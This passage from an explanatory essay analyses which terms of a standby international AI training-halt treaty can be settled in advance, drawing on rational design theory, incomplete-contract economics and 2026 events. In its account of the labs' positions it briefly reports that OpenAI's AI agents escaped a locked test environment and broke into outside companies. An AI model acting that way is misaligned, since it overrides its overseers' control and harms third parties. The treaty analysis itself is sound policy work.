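# Which terms of an international AI halt can be settled before a crisis and which must wait

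## What a standby AI halt agreement is and which terms it needs

A standby AI halt agreement is a treaty that states conclude in advance and that obliges them to stop training the most advanced AI systems only if a stated condition is met. This condition, called the trigger, can be an event or a decision. As of December 2026, no such agreement is in force, but there is one full draft of a related treaty and one outline of a conditional treaty. AI companies, their employees and the US and Chinese governments have also said a good deal about a halt, which most of them call a "pause".

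### Training, computing power and FLOP

Developers make an AI model through a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process large amounts of data to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Using the finished model is called inference. Under a halt on training alone, people could keep using existing models.

The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to an estimate in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Treaty drafters like this measure for two main reasons, according to a review of earlier proposals in *International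 Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). More computing power has tended to produce more capable models, and chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can find and count them. The review also records the standing objection that the link between computing power and capability is an observed pattern rather than a law of nature.

The AI training and related work that a treaty's halt would stop is its covered training.

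### Halting now, halting on a condition, or signing nothing

In a hypothetical case with two powers, State A leads in AI and State B is about seven months behind. They meet to sign a standby halt agreement in January 2027, and signs of danger appear in January 2030.

If they signed an immediate halt, both stopped when the treaty took effect and gave up three years of new models to avoid a danger that had not yet appeared. If they signed a standby halt agreement, both kept training, perhaps with inspectors watching, and both must stop in January 2030 if the signs of danger meet the trigger. If they signed nothing, A has to choose between stopping alone and continuing to train while its diplomats negotiate a treaty from scratch. Stopping alone gains little time, since Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese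 company caught up.

A state that signs a treaty accepts its text, usually before the duties in it bind anyone. Those duties become binding when the treaty enters into force, commonly once a set number or list of states has ratified it, that is, approved it at home. A technical annex holds numbers and methods, and the parties can often change it by a quicker procedure than the main text requires. An amendment changes the treaty itself and normally needs the parties' consent.

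A treaty can take decades to enter into force after it is signed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and twenty years later eight states whose ratification was required had still not ratified it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT*. A standby halt agreement must enter into force and then wait for its trigger before the halt begins. A and B could sign in January 2027 and find three years later that the trigger has been met but the treaty does not yet bind them.

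### The terms such a text needs

When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, called for the option of a joint pause in June 2026, it named a few of the necessary rules: what would trigger a pause, what would lift it and who would oversee it, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control*. A text that two rival powers could operate needs more than that. For A and B it would have to answer at least these questions:

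- Which training, and which research, does the halt cover?
- How does each side check that the other has stopped, and when may the inspectors start work?
- What sets the halt off, and does anyone have to decide that it has happened?
- Who decides the questions that the text does not answer, and by what vote?
- Does anyone compensate those who lose by stopping?
- May a state carry on with military work, or excuse itself on grounds of national security?
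- What ends the halt, and how may a party leave?
- When does the treaty enter into force, and how do the parties amend it?

A drafter can handle each term in one of three ways. A term is *settled now* if the text fixes its content at signature. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction, settled the exit term in its draft treaty, which requires a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving.

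A term has its *procedure settled now* if its content is left for later but the text fixes who decides it, by what vote, by when, and what applies until then. For example, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the same draft, the director-general of the treaty's technical body may change key thresholds in an emergency. The change takes effect immediately for up to thirty days. To remain in force after that, it needs approval from the Executive Council, which acts by unanimous consensus.

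A term is *left open* if the text fixes neither its content nor a procedure for deciding it. Suppose A and B promise to "consult in good faith on fair compensation". The clause doesn't specify who decides, by what vote or by what date, and it sets no rule for the meantime. A term with a settled procedure also puts off the content, but it gives A and B a way to get an answer when they disagree, which this clause does not.

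### The drafter's dilemma

In January 2027 the negotiators for A and B do not know which capability will matter or how much computing power a dangerous model will need. By January 2030 they know far more and would write better technical terms.

Negotiators who wait for a crisis would also know who gains from each clause. Suppose side A leads side B by seven months in 2027, and they consider a rule that everyone stops where they stand. Neither knows whether the lead will grow, shrink or change hands before a halt is triggered, so each can accept the rule as fair, or at least as a tolerable gamble. If they instead negotiate the rule during a crisis in 2030, and A is still seven months ahead, both will know that it preserves A's lead. B will ask for seven months to catch up, A will refuse, and the signs of danger will get worse in the meantime.

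Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, makes a similar point about a more modest deal, in which the United States and China would monitor each other's large training runs without capping them. Daley thinks such a deal is most plausible while neither side can be certain that a lead will last, because a side that expects its lead to become decisive has no reason to join.

Daley's historical example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt a government should tolerate, not seismologists' findings. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. The two sides also had other differences, so the numbers alone do not explain the failure, but the episode shows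 how firmly governments can commit to a figure that no technical finding dictates. Daley proposes that the two sides test verification methods together before their treaty positions harden. The best precedent for this is the Group of Scientific Experts, whose work contributed to the later test-ban treaty but took two decades.

So there is a case for going early and a case for going late, and each has an extreme version.

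One extreme is to settle every term now. Scher and colleagues make the best arguments for this, although they are arguing for something stronger, a halt that starts immediately. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so states that wait for a sign may get it too late. Verification also gets harder with every year of delay, because chips spread and governments may build secret facilities. And once someone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, the treaty must control use as well as training. If the text were already complete, the parties would not have to negotiate it under these conditions.

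A complete text written in 2027 would be wrong in many places by 2030. The same paper cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. If that rate held from January 2027 to January 2030, the requirement would drop by a factor of 27, and a FLOP limit fixed in the main text would allow models that its drafters meant to stop. Detail also makes agreement harder to reach, since every concrete sacrifice gives some ministry a reason to object. MIRI's drafters did not try to settle everything, as their thirty-day emergency rule shows.

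The opposite extreme is to negotiate only once the danger is plain. The main argument for waiting is that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, which Scholefield and colleagues concede even though they want a treaty soon. Without a visible danger, a treaty may attract no signatures. Negotiators who have seen the danger can also fit the definitions to it, and if it never comes, nobody has wasted effort or given anything up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related argument about halts themselves in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones.

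But talks take time. If A stops training during seven months of talks, it could lose its whole lead, so it will probably keep training. Verification would take even longer. Anthropic conceded in June that earlier regimes for checking arms agreements took decades to build and added, "We don't have that long" (quoted in Goldstein, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*).

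The case for settling a term before a crisis differs from term to term. By waiting, negotiators learn a great deal about some terms and almost nothing about others, and only some terms become harder to agree on once the parties know their relative positions.

### What exists in December 2026

The most complete text is the draft MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles and starts with a coalition led by the United States and China, which form the initial Executive Council. The draft bans training runs above a FLOP limit, requires approval and monitoring for smaller ones, and restricts research that would lead towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Owners of any cluster larger than sixteen top-end, H100-class chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. As a last resort, members could take targeted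 cyber or military action against a project to build superintelligence.

States would sign a standby halt agreement in advance, and its prohibitions would apply only once a trigger was met. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is not a standby agreement because it has no trigger, and its prohibitions would apply as soon as it took effect. They want the text "ready to implement once the political will to do so exists", and they admit that the will does not exist yet. Until it does, the treaty would remain unsigned.

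Scholefield and colleagues came closer to the idea with their proposal for a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under audit by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to make sure that its development paused. This proposal specifies a trigger and who decides whether it has been met, but the pause would cover only that model, and A's other laboratories could carry on.

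The laboratories' own positions are mostly conditional promises. On June 4, 2026, the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that AI systems may soon design and train their own successors. The institute argued that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. PYMNTS pointed out in *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* that Anthropic did not offer to go first. In February, the company had dropped its pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures guaranteed in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

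Critics questioned both Anthropic's motive and its premise. The statement came days after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, as a commentary from Fudan University, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), also noted. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) pointed out that three years after the first open letter for a pause, humanity had survived and American unemployment was 4.3%. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, for *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that a pause was "literally impossible". For a treaty drafter, that objection matters more than doubts about Anthropic's sincerity, since a treaty would bind the company whatever its motives. The objection rests largely on the expectation that some rival would never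 agree.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training and that "we may have to pace" AI development, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared with more than 1,200 signatures from employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", in the text that thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing technical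 and governance tools, but did not ask for a halt.

In the autumn essays, Amodei supports slower progress but opposes a general pause. The September essay ends with global coordination but states that pacing does not mean halting training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A December 6 post was slightly more open to a pause. Amodei wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China, and that the chances of China joining were "very low", "but we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026).

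Governments have done less than the laboratories have said. Washington can act quickly against its own companies. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models, but that was a domestic order. Before the US-China dialogue on AI in September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two countries to establish a way to define urgent safety concerns, which any shared trigger would need. The White House then announced a channel through which the two countries can report AI incidents to each other. B could learn through this channel in January 2030 that something had gone wrong in one of A's laboratories, but neither state would have to stop training.

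## Sorting the terms by the kind of uncertainty behind them

To tell which terms gain from waiting, a drafter needs some account of why treaties contain the clauses they do. Rational design theory, a research programme in political science, offers one. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) assumes that states write treaties deliberately, to serve their own interests, and that treaties differ because their signatories face different problems. If that is right, a drafter can identify the problem behind a term and infer what kind of clause it needs.

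### Five design features and the problems behind them

The theory compares treaties on five features. Membership is who may join, and scope is which issues the treaty covers. Centralisation is how far a single body carries out tasks such as collecting information, hosting negotiations or judging disputes, whether or not it has the power to punish. Control is mostly a matter of votes and vetoes. Flexibility is how the parties adjust when circumstances change. Adaptive flexibility gives one party relief while the rules stay the same, usually through an escape clause, such as one that lets A run a banned model for a month to answer a cyberattack. Transformative flexibility changes the rules for everyone, as when A and B lower the FLOP limit for both, or when a treaty expires and the parties negotiate another.

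Koremenos and colleagues trace these features to a handful of problems. In a distribution problem, several deals would be better than none, but the parties rank them differently. An enforcement problem is an incentive to cheat on whichever deal they choose. The number of parties matters, and so do inequalities among them. The last problem is uncertainty, which comes in three kinds:

- *Uncertainty about behaviour* is not knowing what others are doing. B can see that one of A's data centres draws power, but not whether it is training a model or serving customers.
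- *Uncertainty about the state of the world* is not knowing what actions will lead to. Neither A nor B knows how much computing power a dangerous model will take in 2030.
- *Uncertainty about preferences* is not knowing what others want. A cannot tell whether B wants a halt because it fears an accident or because it is seven months behind.

The predictions are sixteen "conjectures", each linking one problem to one feature. Two matter most for a halt. The first is that flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world. A rigid promise may turn out badly, but a state that promises nothing loses the gains from cooperation, so risk-averse states look for a promise they can adjust.

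The second is that centralisation increases with uncertainty about behaviour. Two states can hold each other to an agreement by threatening to retaliate, but only if each knows when the other has cheated. If they often guess wrong, they will punish innocent acts and miss real violations. A central body that gathers and interprets the evidence makes retaliation more accurate.

Flexibility cannot replace verification because, as Koremenos and colleagues point out, it does nothing to reduce uncertainty about behaviour. Suppose A and B leave both the FLOP limit and the inspection rules until 2030. After three years of experiments they will know a good deal more about the right limit, but they will have learned nothing about whether the other side cheats unless inspectors have been at work in the meantime. A drafter who postpones verification because the technology is moving fast has confused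 uncertainty about the technology with uncertainty about the other side's behaviour.

Several other conjectures bear on a halt. Centralisation should also increase with the incentive to cheat. Individual control should increase with uncertainty about the world, since risk-averse states want a veto over decisions they cannot foresee. Flexibility should increase with the distribution problem and decrease with the number of parties, because renegotiation is harder with more parties. A and B can therefore renegotiate more often than a hundred states could.

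All of this assumes that states value their future dealings enough to sustain cooperation. In a footnote, Koremenos and colleagues exclude crises, in which "immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term considerations". So the theory fits the negotiations of January 2027 much better than January 2030, when the same treaty would have to hold.

### How well the treaty record fits

In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) summed up eight case studies of the conjectures and counted nearly 70% of the findings as strongly positive and about 11% as strongly negative. The link between flexibility and uncertainty about the world held in all five studies that examined it, and the link between centralisation and uncertainty about behaviour held in two out of three. In the third, on international aviation, states relied on strong individual control instead of centralisation.

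The idea that states restrict membership when cheating is tempting was not supported by any of the three studies that examined it. One reason is that keeping a polluter out of a pollution treaty leaves it free to pollute. Likewise, expelling a state from a halt would release it from the duty to stop.

Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, thought this verdict too generous. Nine of the sixteen conjectures came up in two case studies or fewer. The case authors also tended to record only whether uncertainty was present, although nearly every international problem involves some uncertainty and the theory is about how much there is. Five of the eight cases were economic. The two on security dealt with prisoners of war and NATO's admission criteria, so no case tested the theory on a treaty limiting weapons, which a halt most resembles.

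Koremenos's later work answers part of this criticism by using random samples of treaties from economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) tested a formal model of treaty duration on one such sample. A fixed term works as insurance, because if events turn against a party, it is bound only until the agreement expires. The model predicts more fixed terms where uncertainty is greater, where states are more averse to risk and where such terms are easier to use. The data supported these predictions.

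Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* examines treaties registered with the United Nations. The typical agreement has a fixed term, which is surprising if states make their promises credible by binding themselves. Just over half of the agreements provide for monitoring. Among disarmament agreements, 63% formally involve an intergovernmental organisation in the monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. The typical agreement has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. In an earlier sample of 149 agreements, cited by Koremenos and colleagues, 24% of human rights agreements had an escape clause, compared with 5.4% of economic agreements. The wording of the average agreement is "somewhat precise", and economic agreements are far more precise than human rights agreements.

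The disarmament figure is the most useful of these for a halt. Disarming states badly need to know what their rivals are doing, and most disarmament agreements do bring in a central monitor. The figures on duration are harder to reconcile with the theory. Koremenos and colleagues describe environmental problems as full of scientific uncertainty, yet just over half of environmental agreements have a fixed term, compared with more than 80% of economic ones. Environmental treaties may get their flexibility in other ways, or uncertainty may explain less than the theory requires.

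*Design in Context* (Copelovitch and Putnam, 2014) reanalysed the evidence on fixed terms, exit clauses and dispute settlement, and found that existing agreements between the same parties had a substantial effect on the design of new ones. That makes sense if states reuse what has worked. A and B would have little to reuse if, like the United States and China in December 2026, they shared only a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

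### What an escape should cost

A party can abuse flexibility to avoid its obligations. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, asked how heavily a state should be penalized for using an escape clause. In their model, two governments bargain over the penalty and then play a repeated trade game in which each has a reason to protect its own firms. Every period brings an unpredictable domestic political shock. After a bad one, a government may raise barriers, accept the penalty and return to the agreement with its reputation intact.

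An invented example shows why the penalty for using the escape clause must be moderate. Suppose breaking the rules is worth 2 to a government in an ordinary month and 12 in a terrible one, and the treaty's future benefits are worth 10. If the penalty is 1, the government uses the clause every month and the treaty restrains nobody. If the penalty is 11, using the clause in a terrible month yields 12 − 11 = 1, while abandoning the treaty yields 12 − 10 = 2, so the government abandons it. If the penalty is between 2 and 10, the government obeys in ordinary months, and in a terrible one it uses the clause, accepts the penalty and then returns to compliance.

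Temporary exceptions do less lasting damage in trade than in AI, though. A tariff that lasts a month does roughly a month's damage, but a month of forbidden training may produce a model that the state keeps, and no later payment would undo that. If the month were worth 1,000 to A, a penalty below 10 would not deter it and a penalty above 10 would drive it out of the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet strategic weapons, had no escape clause. If a halt is to have a security exception, A and B should set its limits and the penalty for using it when they sign.

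### Power, and dangers nobody can list

Duffield's more serious criticism is that the theory does not properly account for power. Koremenos and colleagues accept that power needs fuller treatment, and the climate talks show why. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, studied those talks using meeting records and interviews instead of inferring motives from the finished text.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 fits the theory well. Delegates were unsure how severe warming would be and what cuts would cost. They included five-year commitment periods, scientific reviews and several ways to meet a target, from cutting emissions at home to buying credits abroad.

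But Kyoto left many details of these options for later. It also could not enter into force until industrialised countries with 55% of that group's emissions had ratified it. When the United States, with 36%, pulled out in 2001, Canada, Japan and Russia became almost indispensable. That July, negotiators in Bonn set Russia's allowance for carbon absorbed by managed forests at 17.6 million tonnes a year. In November, Russia threatened not to ratify and got 33 million. According to Thompson, the talks on such allowances shrank the average cut from 5.2% to about 2%. The treaty became more flexible while uncertainty persisted, as the theory predicts, but mainly because some governments wanted cheaper targets and had the leverage to get them.

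Leaving the content of a term until later is risky in a halt treaty. If two governments put off a term, the treaty should say what applies if they fail to agree. Otherwise, the side whose participation is essential will hold out for more. Governments can also exaggerate uncertainty. Saudi Arabia repeatedly asked for more study before the Kyoto negotiations began, and in 2030 whichever side wants to keep training will probably say the signs of danger are inconclusive.

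Thompson also separates general uncertainty, which affects everyone, from uncertainty that affects some parties more than others. General uncertainty calls for changing the rules for all parties, and the other kind calls for relief to individual ones. Uncertainty about how much computing power is dangerous is general, so A and B need a way to reset the FLOP limit for both. Uncertainty about which of them will lose more by stopping is the other kind, and may call for compensation or a narrow exception.

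Alexander Wendt, whom the editors of the case studies invited to respond, made the deeper objection that the project treats uncertainty as risk, meaning a list of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Koremenos and colleagues conceded this but replied that states do not build extensive institutions to deal with problems they don't understand. Negotiators first spend much of their time reaching a shared understanding, as they did in the early years of the climate talks.

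The reply works only partly for AI. A and B could put rough odds on their FLOP limit being ten times too high, and they could correct that error if the limit were adjustable. But they cannot put odds on a danger that nobody has described, so someone must have the authority to decide matters the agreement does not cover, which is called a residual decision right.

### Whether early bargaining is easier

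A and B may accept a rule in 2027 because neither knows who will lead in 2030. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this the veil of uncertainty. People who choose lasting rules cannot foresee their future positions, so they have reason to want rules they could accept in any position. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to bargaining between states.

How much the veil of uncertainty helps depends on each side's odds of leading. Suppose that under a rule that everyone stops where they stand, whoever leads when the halt begins gains *L* and the other side loses *L*. If both sides think A will lead with probability *p*, A's expected gain and B's expected loss are both *pL* − (1 − *p*)*L*, or (2*p* − 1)*L*. At *p* = 0.5, the rule favors neither side. If A's present lead puts *p* at 0.8, the rule is worth 0.6*L* to A, and B will want something in return. By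 2030, *p* is close to 1 and nearly all of *L* is in dispute. Signing early would reduce the amount in dispute in this example by about 40%, which is useful but still leaves much to negotiate.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives a reason to expect early talks to be hard. Fearon models cooperation in two phases. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, each holding out in the hope that the other will give way. They then enforce the deal in a repeated game that tempts each to cheat. The longer they expect the deal to last, the easier it is to enforce, because a cheat has more future cooperation to lose. But a longer-lasting deal is also worth holding out longer for. Ignoring discounting, a clause worth 1 a year to a state is worth 2 in a two-year deal and 20 in a twenty-year deal, so the state will accept far more delay to win the clause in the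 longer deal.

A standby agreement may make this worse. In January 2027 no danger is in sight, so a month's delay does little harm and both sides can hold out. By January 2030 each month of delay does serious harm, which ought to make them settle faster.

The veil and Fearon's effect apply to different terms, however. Holding out makes sense only for a state that knows which version of a clause it prefers. A and B already know their preferences on some terms, such as who gets a veto or whose inspectors enter whose buildings. Early talks on those terms will be hard, and waiting will not change what either state prefers. When neither state knows whom a rule will favor, both have less reason to hold out, but this advantage of negotiating early disappears by 2030.

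Koremenos and colleagues suggest that shorter agreements lower the stakes. Rosendorff and Milner argue that escape clauses do too, because a party can later soften a division of gains it dislikes. But a standby agreement cannot simply adopt a short term. A three-year treaty signed in January 2027 would expire in January 2030, just as the signs of danger appeared, and A and B would have to negotiate again, this time knowing who was ahead. It would be safer if the treaty itself had no expiry date and only its numbers expired, with the text specifying what applies until the parties agree on new ones.

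### The objection that rivals would break it anyway

All this drafting is wasted if A and B would cheat. Muhammad Amir makes that case in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, a 2026 article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs. Amir criticizes a fair version of the idea, in which a coordinated slowdown at the frontier is triggered by agreed risk thresholds and verified among the few who can build such systems. Amir argues that each side would have to slow down without being able to confirm that its rival had, and that nobody can inspect a model the way they inspect a reactor. Amir's main evidence is that American chip controls did not stop China. Within a year, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone.

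In rational design theory this is an enforcement problem, made worse by uncertainty about behaviour. Koremenos and colleagues measure its severity by how much a state must value the future before it will comply. In the textbook game, let *R* be what a state earns in a month when both comply, *T* what it earns when it cheats and the other complies, and *P* what each earns after the treaty has collapsed. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next month relative to this one. If detection takes *k* months and ends the treaty for good, complying pays only if

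δ^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

With *R* = 3, *T* = 5 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If inspectors catch a cheat within a month, a δ of 0.5 is enough. If they need a year, δ must be at least about 0.94. If secret training is far more valuable, with *T* = 41, δ must be at least 0.95 even with detection in a month, and about 0.996 if detection takes a year.

Amir is right that the temptation could be very large and detection slow. If one hidden training run gave B a decisive advantage, A would have no later round in which to retaliate, and the formula would no longer apply. But the chip controls are weak evidence of how China would treat a promise of its own, because Washington imposed them and China had promised nothing. The comparison with reactors also leaves out the chips behind a large training run, which inspectors can count. The objection still mostly holds for small experiments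 and new algorithms, which are much harder to check.

Once the trigger is met, B's incentive to cheat depends heavily on what the two sides believe. If the signs convince B that an uncontrolled model could harm B itself, *T* falls, and if it falls below *R*, B has no reason to cheat. If only A is convinced, B's temptation is as strong as before. Amir prefers restraints that a state would want whatever its rival did, such as human control over lethal force. A halt would be closer to that kind of restraint if both sides believed in the danger.

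Even where the objection is correct, it is not a reason to wait. The parties to a halt negotiated in 2030 would face the same temptation, with no inspectors in place. If detection proves impossible, no halt will hold, whenever the parties write it.

### A first sorting for A and B

The halt is a hard case on the theory's variables. The number of parties is the only easy one, because two states can renegotiate without much difficulty, although A, as the leader, may demand more control. The enforcement problem is severe, and the distribution problem goes from moderate in 2027 to severe by 2030. Uncertainty is high about both behaviour and the state of the world. Inspectors can start reducing the uncertainty about behaviour at once, but only time and research will reduce the uncertainty about the world.

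Uncertainty about states' preferences is also high. Koremenos and colleagues suggest making membership burdensome, since a state that does not intend to comply is less likely to accept the burden. Admitting inspectors in 2027, three years before any halt, would be one such burden.

So A and B should postpone deciding a term's content when waiting will bring knowledge that both lack. They should settle it early when waiting would mainly reveal who gains from it, or when the preparations take years. The table's classifications are judgments, and a reader with different views about the technology might classify a row or two differently.

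| Term | Main problem behind it | What waiting until 2030 would bring | First sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered training | Uncertainty about the world, shared by both | Much better numbers | Purpose settled now; procedure settled now for the FLOP limit |
| Verification | Uncertainty about behaviour | No record of what the other side did, and three lost years | Duties settled now; procedure settled now for technical methods |
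| Trigger | Uncertainty about the world, and a motive to deny the danger | Better indicators, and a leader with reason to dispute them | Procedure settled now |
| Questions the text does not answer | Dangers nobody can list | Some of the surprises, with the winners known | Procedure settled now |
| Compensation | Distribution | Exact losses, and a fight over them | Formula settled now; procedure settled now for the sums |
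| Security exceptions | Enforcement | Urgent reasons to claim one | Settled now |
| Ending the halt | Uncertainty about the world | Knowledge of what caused the danger | Procedure settled now |
| Leaving the treaty | Enforcement | A known loser with a reason to go | Settled now |
| Entry into force and amendment | Distribution, through holding out | More leverage for whoever has not ratified | Settled now |
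| Rules for AI after a halt | Uncertainty about the world | Most of the relevant knowledge | Left open |

Only the last term, how to develop AI after a halt, is left open. Koremenos and colleagues expect risk-averse states to avoid rigid commitments when uncertainty is high and the expected benefit is low. A and B lose little by waiting to agree on this term, because the halt may never happen.

The trigger is the hardest term to place because the conjectures conflict. Uncertainty about the world should make A and B want a veto over any decision to stop, while the temptation to cheat should make them want a central body that can decide without them. Koremenos and colleagues don't explain when states will choose one remedy over another. With only two parties, a veto for each means that the halt begins only if both agree to it in January 2030. Apart from having inspectors in place, they would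 be in the same position without a treaty.

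## Deciding who fills the gaps the text leaves

Six of the ten terms that A and B have to sort leave some of their content to a later procedure, and questions will also arise that neither state foresaw. Somebody will have to settle both in 2030. Economists have studied the same problem in business since the 1980s. They call an agreement that does not cover every circumstance an incomplete contract, and much of their theory concerns who should hold the residual decision right, which is the right to decide what the contract leaves open.

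### Why the text will have gaps

*Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) sets out the three reasons economists usually give for gaps in contracts. The parties cannot foresee every event. Even if they could, describing them all might cost too much. And a clause is of little use if its enforcer cannot check the facts it depends on.

Anyone drafting a halt agreement in 2027 cannot describe the model that will cause alarm in 2030. A list of every kind of AI research, with a rule for each, would take years to negotiate. A ban on experiments "intended to produce a more capable model" would depend on what a laboratory's staff had in mind, which no inspector can see.

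A longer text would still leave gaps. The agreement behind the World Trade Organization (WTO) runs to 24,000 pages and is still far from a complete contract, according to *Rules, Disputes and Renegotiation* (Maggi and Staiger, 2014). Giovanni Maggi wrote in the NBER Reporter (2011) that most WTO disputes concern vague provisions or matters the text doesn't address, not simply the enforcement of clear obligations.

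Because detail takes time and concessions to negotiate, the drafter has to choose which gaps to close. Suppose A and B would lose 2 units by settling a term now and 50 by bargaining over it in a crisis, mostly through delay. If there is a 10% chance that they will ever need the term, leaving it out has an expected loss of 5, so they should settle it now. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 0.5, so they should leave it out. The break-even point is 4%.

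They could also settle only a procedure. Say this costs 0.5 to negotiate and cuts the loss in a crisis from 50 to 5.

| How A and B handle the term | Expected cost at a 10% chance of need | Expected cost at a 1% chance of need |
|---|---|---|
| Settled now | 2 | 2 |
| Procedure settled now | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 |
| Left open | 5 | 0.5 |

When a term has a 1% chance of mattering, leaving it open is slightly better than settling it in advance. But if there are a hundred such terms, each with an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one will matter is about 63%, and the expected loss from leaving them all open is 50. One general clause on who decides unlisted questions would cut that loss to 5, and A and B would have to negotiate it only once. So even when it makes sense to leave almost every unlikely question out of the text, failing to say who decides them can be a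 serious mistake.

### What the holder of the right gains

If a treaty doesn't say who decides a question it leaves open, someone still has the right to decide it. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, use the example of a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If a second print run would be profitable and the contract does not mention one, the owner of the press decides whether to do it. Under a treaty, each government is in the position of the press owner. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that restrictions on states' independence cannot be presumed. So if state A's laboratories find a way to improve models and the treaty does not cover that method, A may use it.

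In Grossman and Hart's model, the second print run goes ahead whoever owns the press. Once the need for it is clear, both sides can see what the contract left out, and they renegotiate at no cost. Ownership changes how they split the gains, because an owner who can refuse gets more. The harm occurs before then, because each side foresees the split and adjusts its investment accordingly.

Oliver Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), illustrates this with a power plant built next to a coal mine. The contract cannot list every impurity that may matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter, and the mine is within its rights to deliver high-ash coal. It can charge a great deal to switch to low-ash coal because the plant has no other supplier nearby. Using another party's sunk investment to extract better terms in this way is called hold-up. A plant owner who foresees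 it may build halfway between several mines and pay more for transport.

The plant could buy the mine, and with it the right to decide whatever their contract leaves open. But the mine's manager would then have less reason to look for improvements, because the new owner could take much of the gain. The right should therefore go to the party whose early investment matters more, even though the party that gives it up will invest less.

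The power plant problem also applies to a halt. Suppose State B can build a chip registry, a record of where each advanced chip on its territory is and who runs it, for 10. The registry would make possible a verified halt worth 16 to the two states together, for a net gain of 6. But the treaty leaves the terms of the halt to be bargained over after B has spent its 10. If the states then split the 16 evenly, B gets 8 and loses 2 overall. B expects this and does not build the registry, so there is no halt in 2030. This loss occurs even though nobody cheated and the bargaining would have gone smoothly, whereas the loss of 50 in the earlier example came from delay in the crisis.

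A could get round this by paying 4 towards the registry at signature, which would leave B 2 ahead and A 4 ahead. Hart points out that such payments work only for investments that a contract can describe. Inspectors can confirm that a registry exists, but a treaty can hardly specify how hard B's officials should work to keep it accurate.

Or the treaty could give B more of the decisions, so that B expects to get more than 10 of the 16. This has a limit too. If A has to spend 4 of its own on inspection tools, A will build only if B's share is below 12, so the share must be between 10 and 12 for both to build.

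The right to fill gaps can also change hands. Hart cites research on venture capital contracts in which founders control the firm while it does well and investors take over if earnings or net worth fall below a stated figure. A similar arrangement would suit a standby halt agreement because each state could fill gaps for itself in ordinary times and a joint body could do so once the trigger is met. But founders and investors can check the figure in the firm's accounts, and A and B would need a measure about as hard to dispute.

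### Whether unforeseen events are really the obstacle

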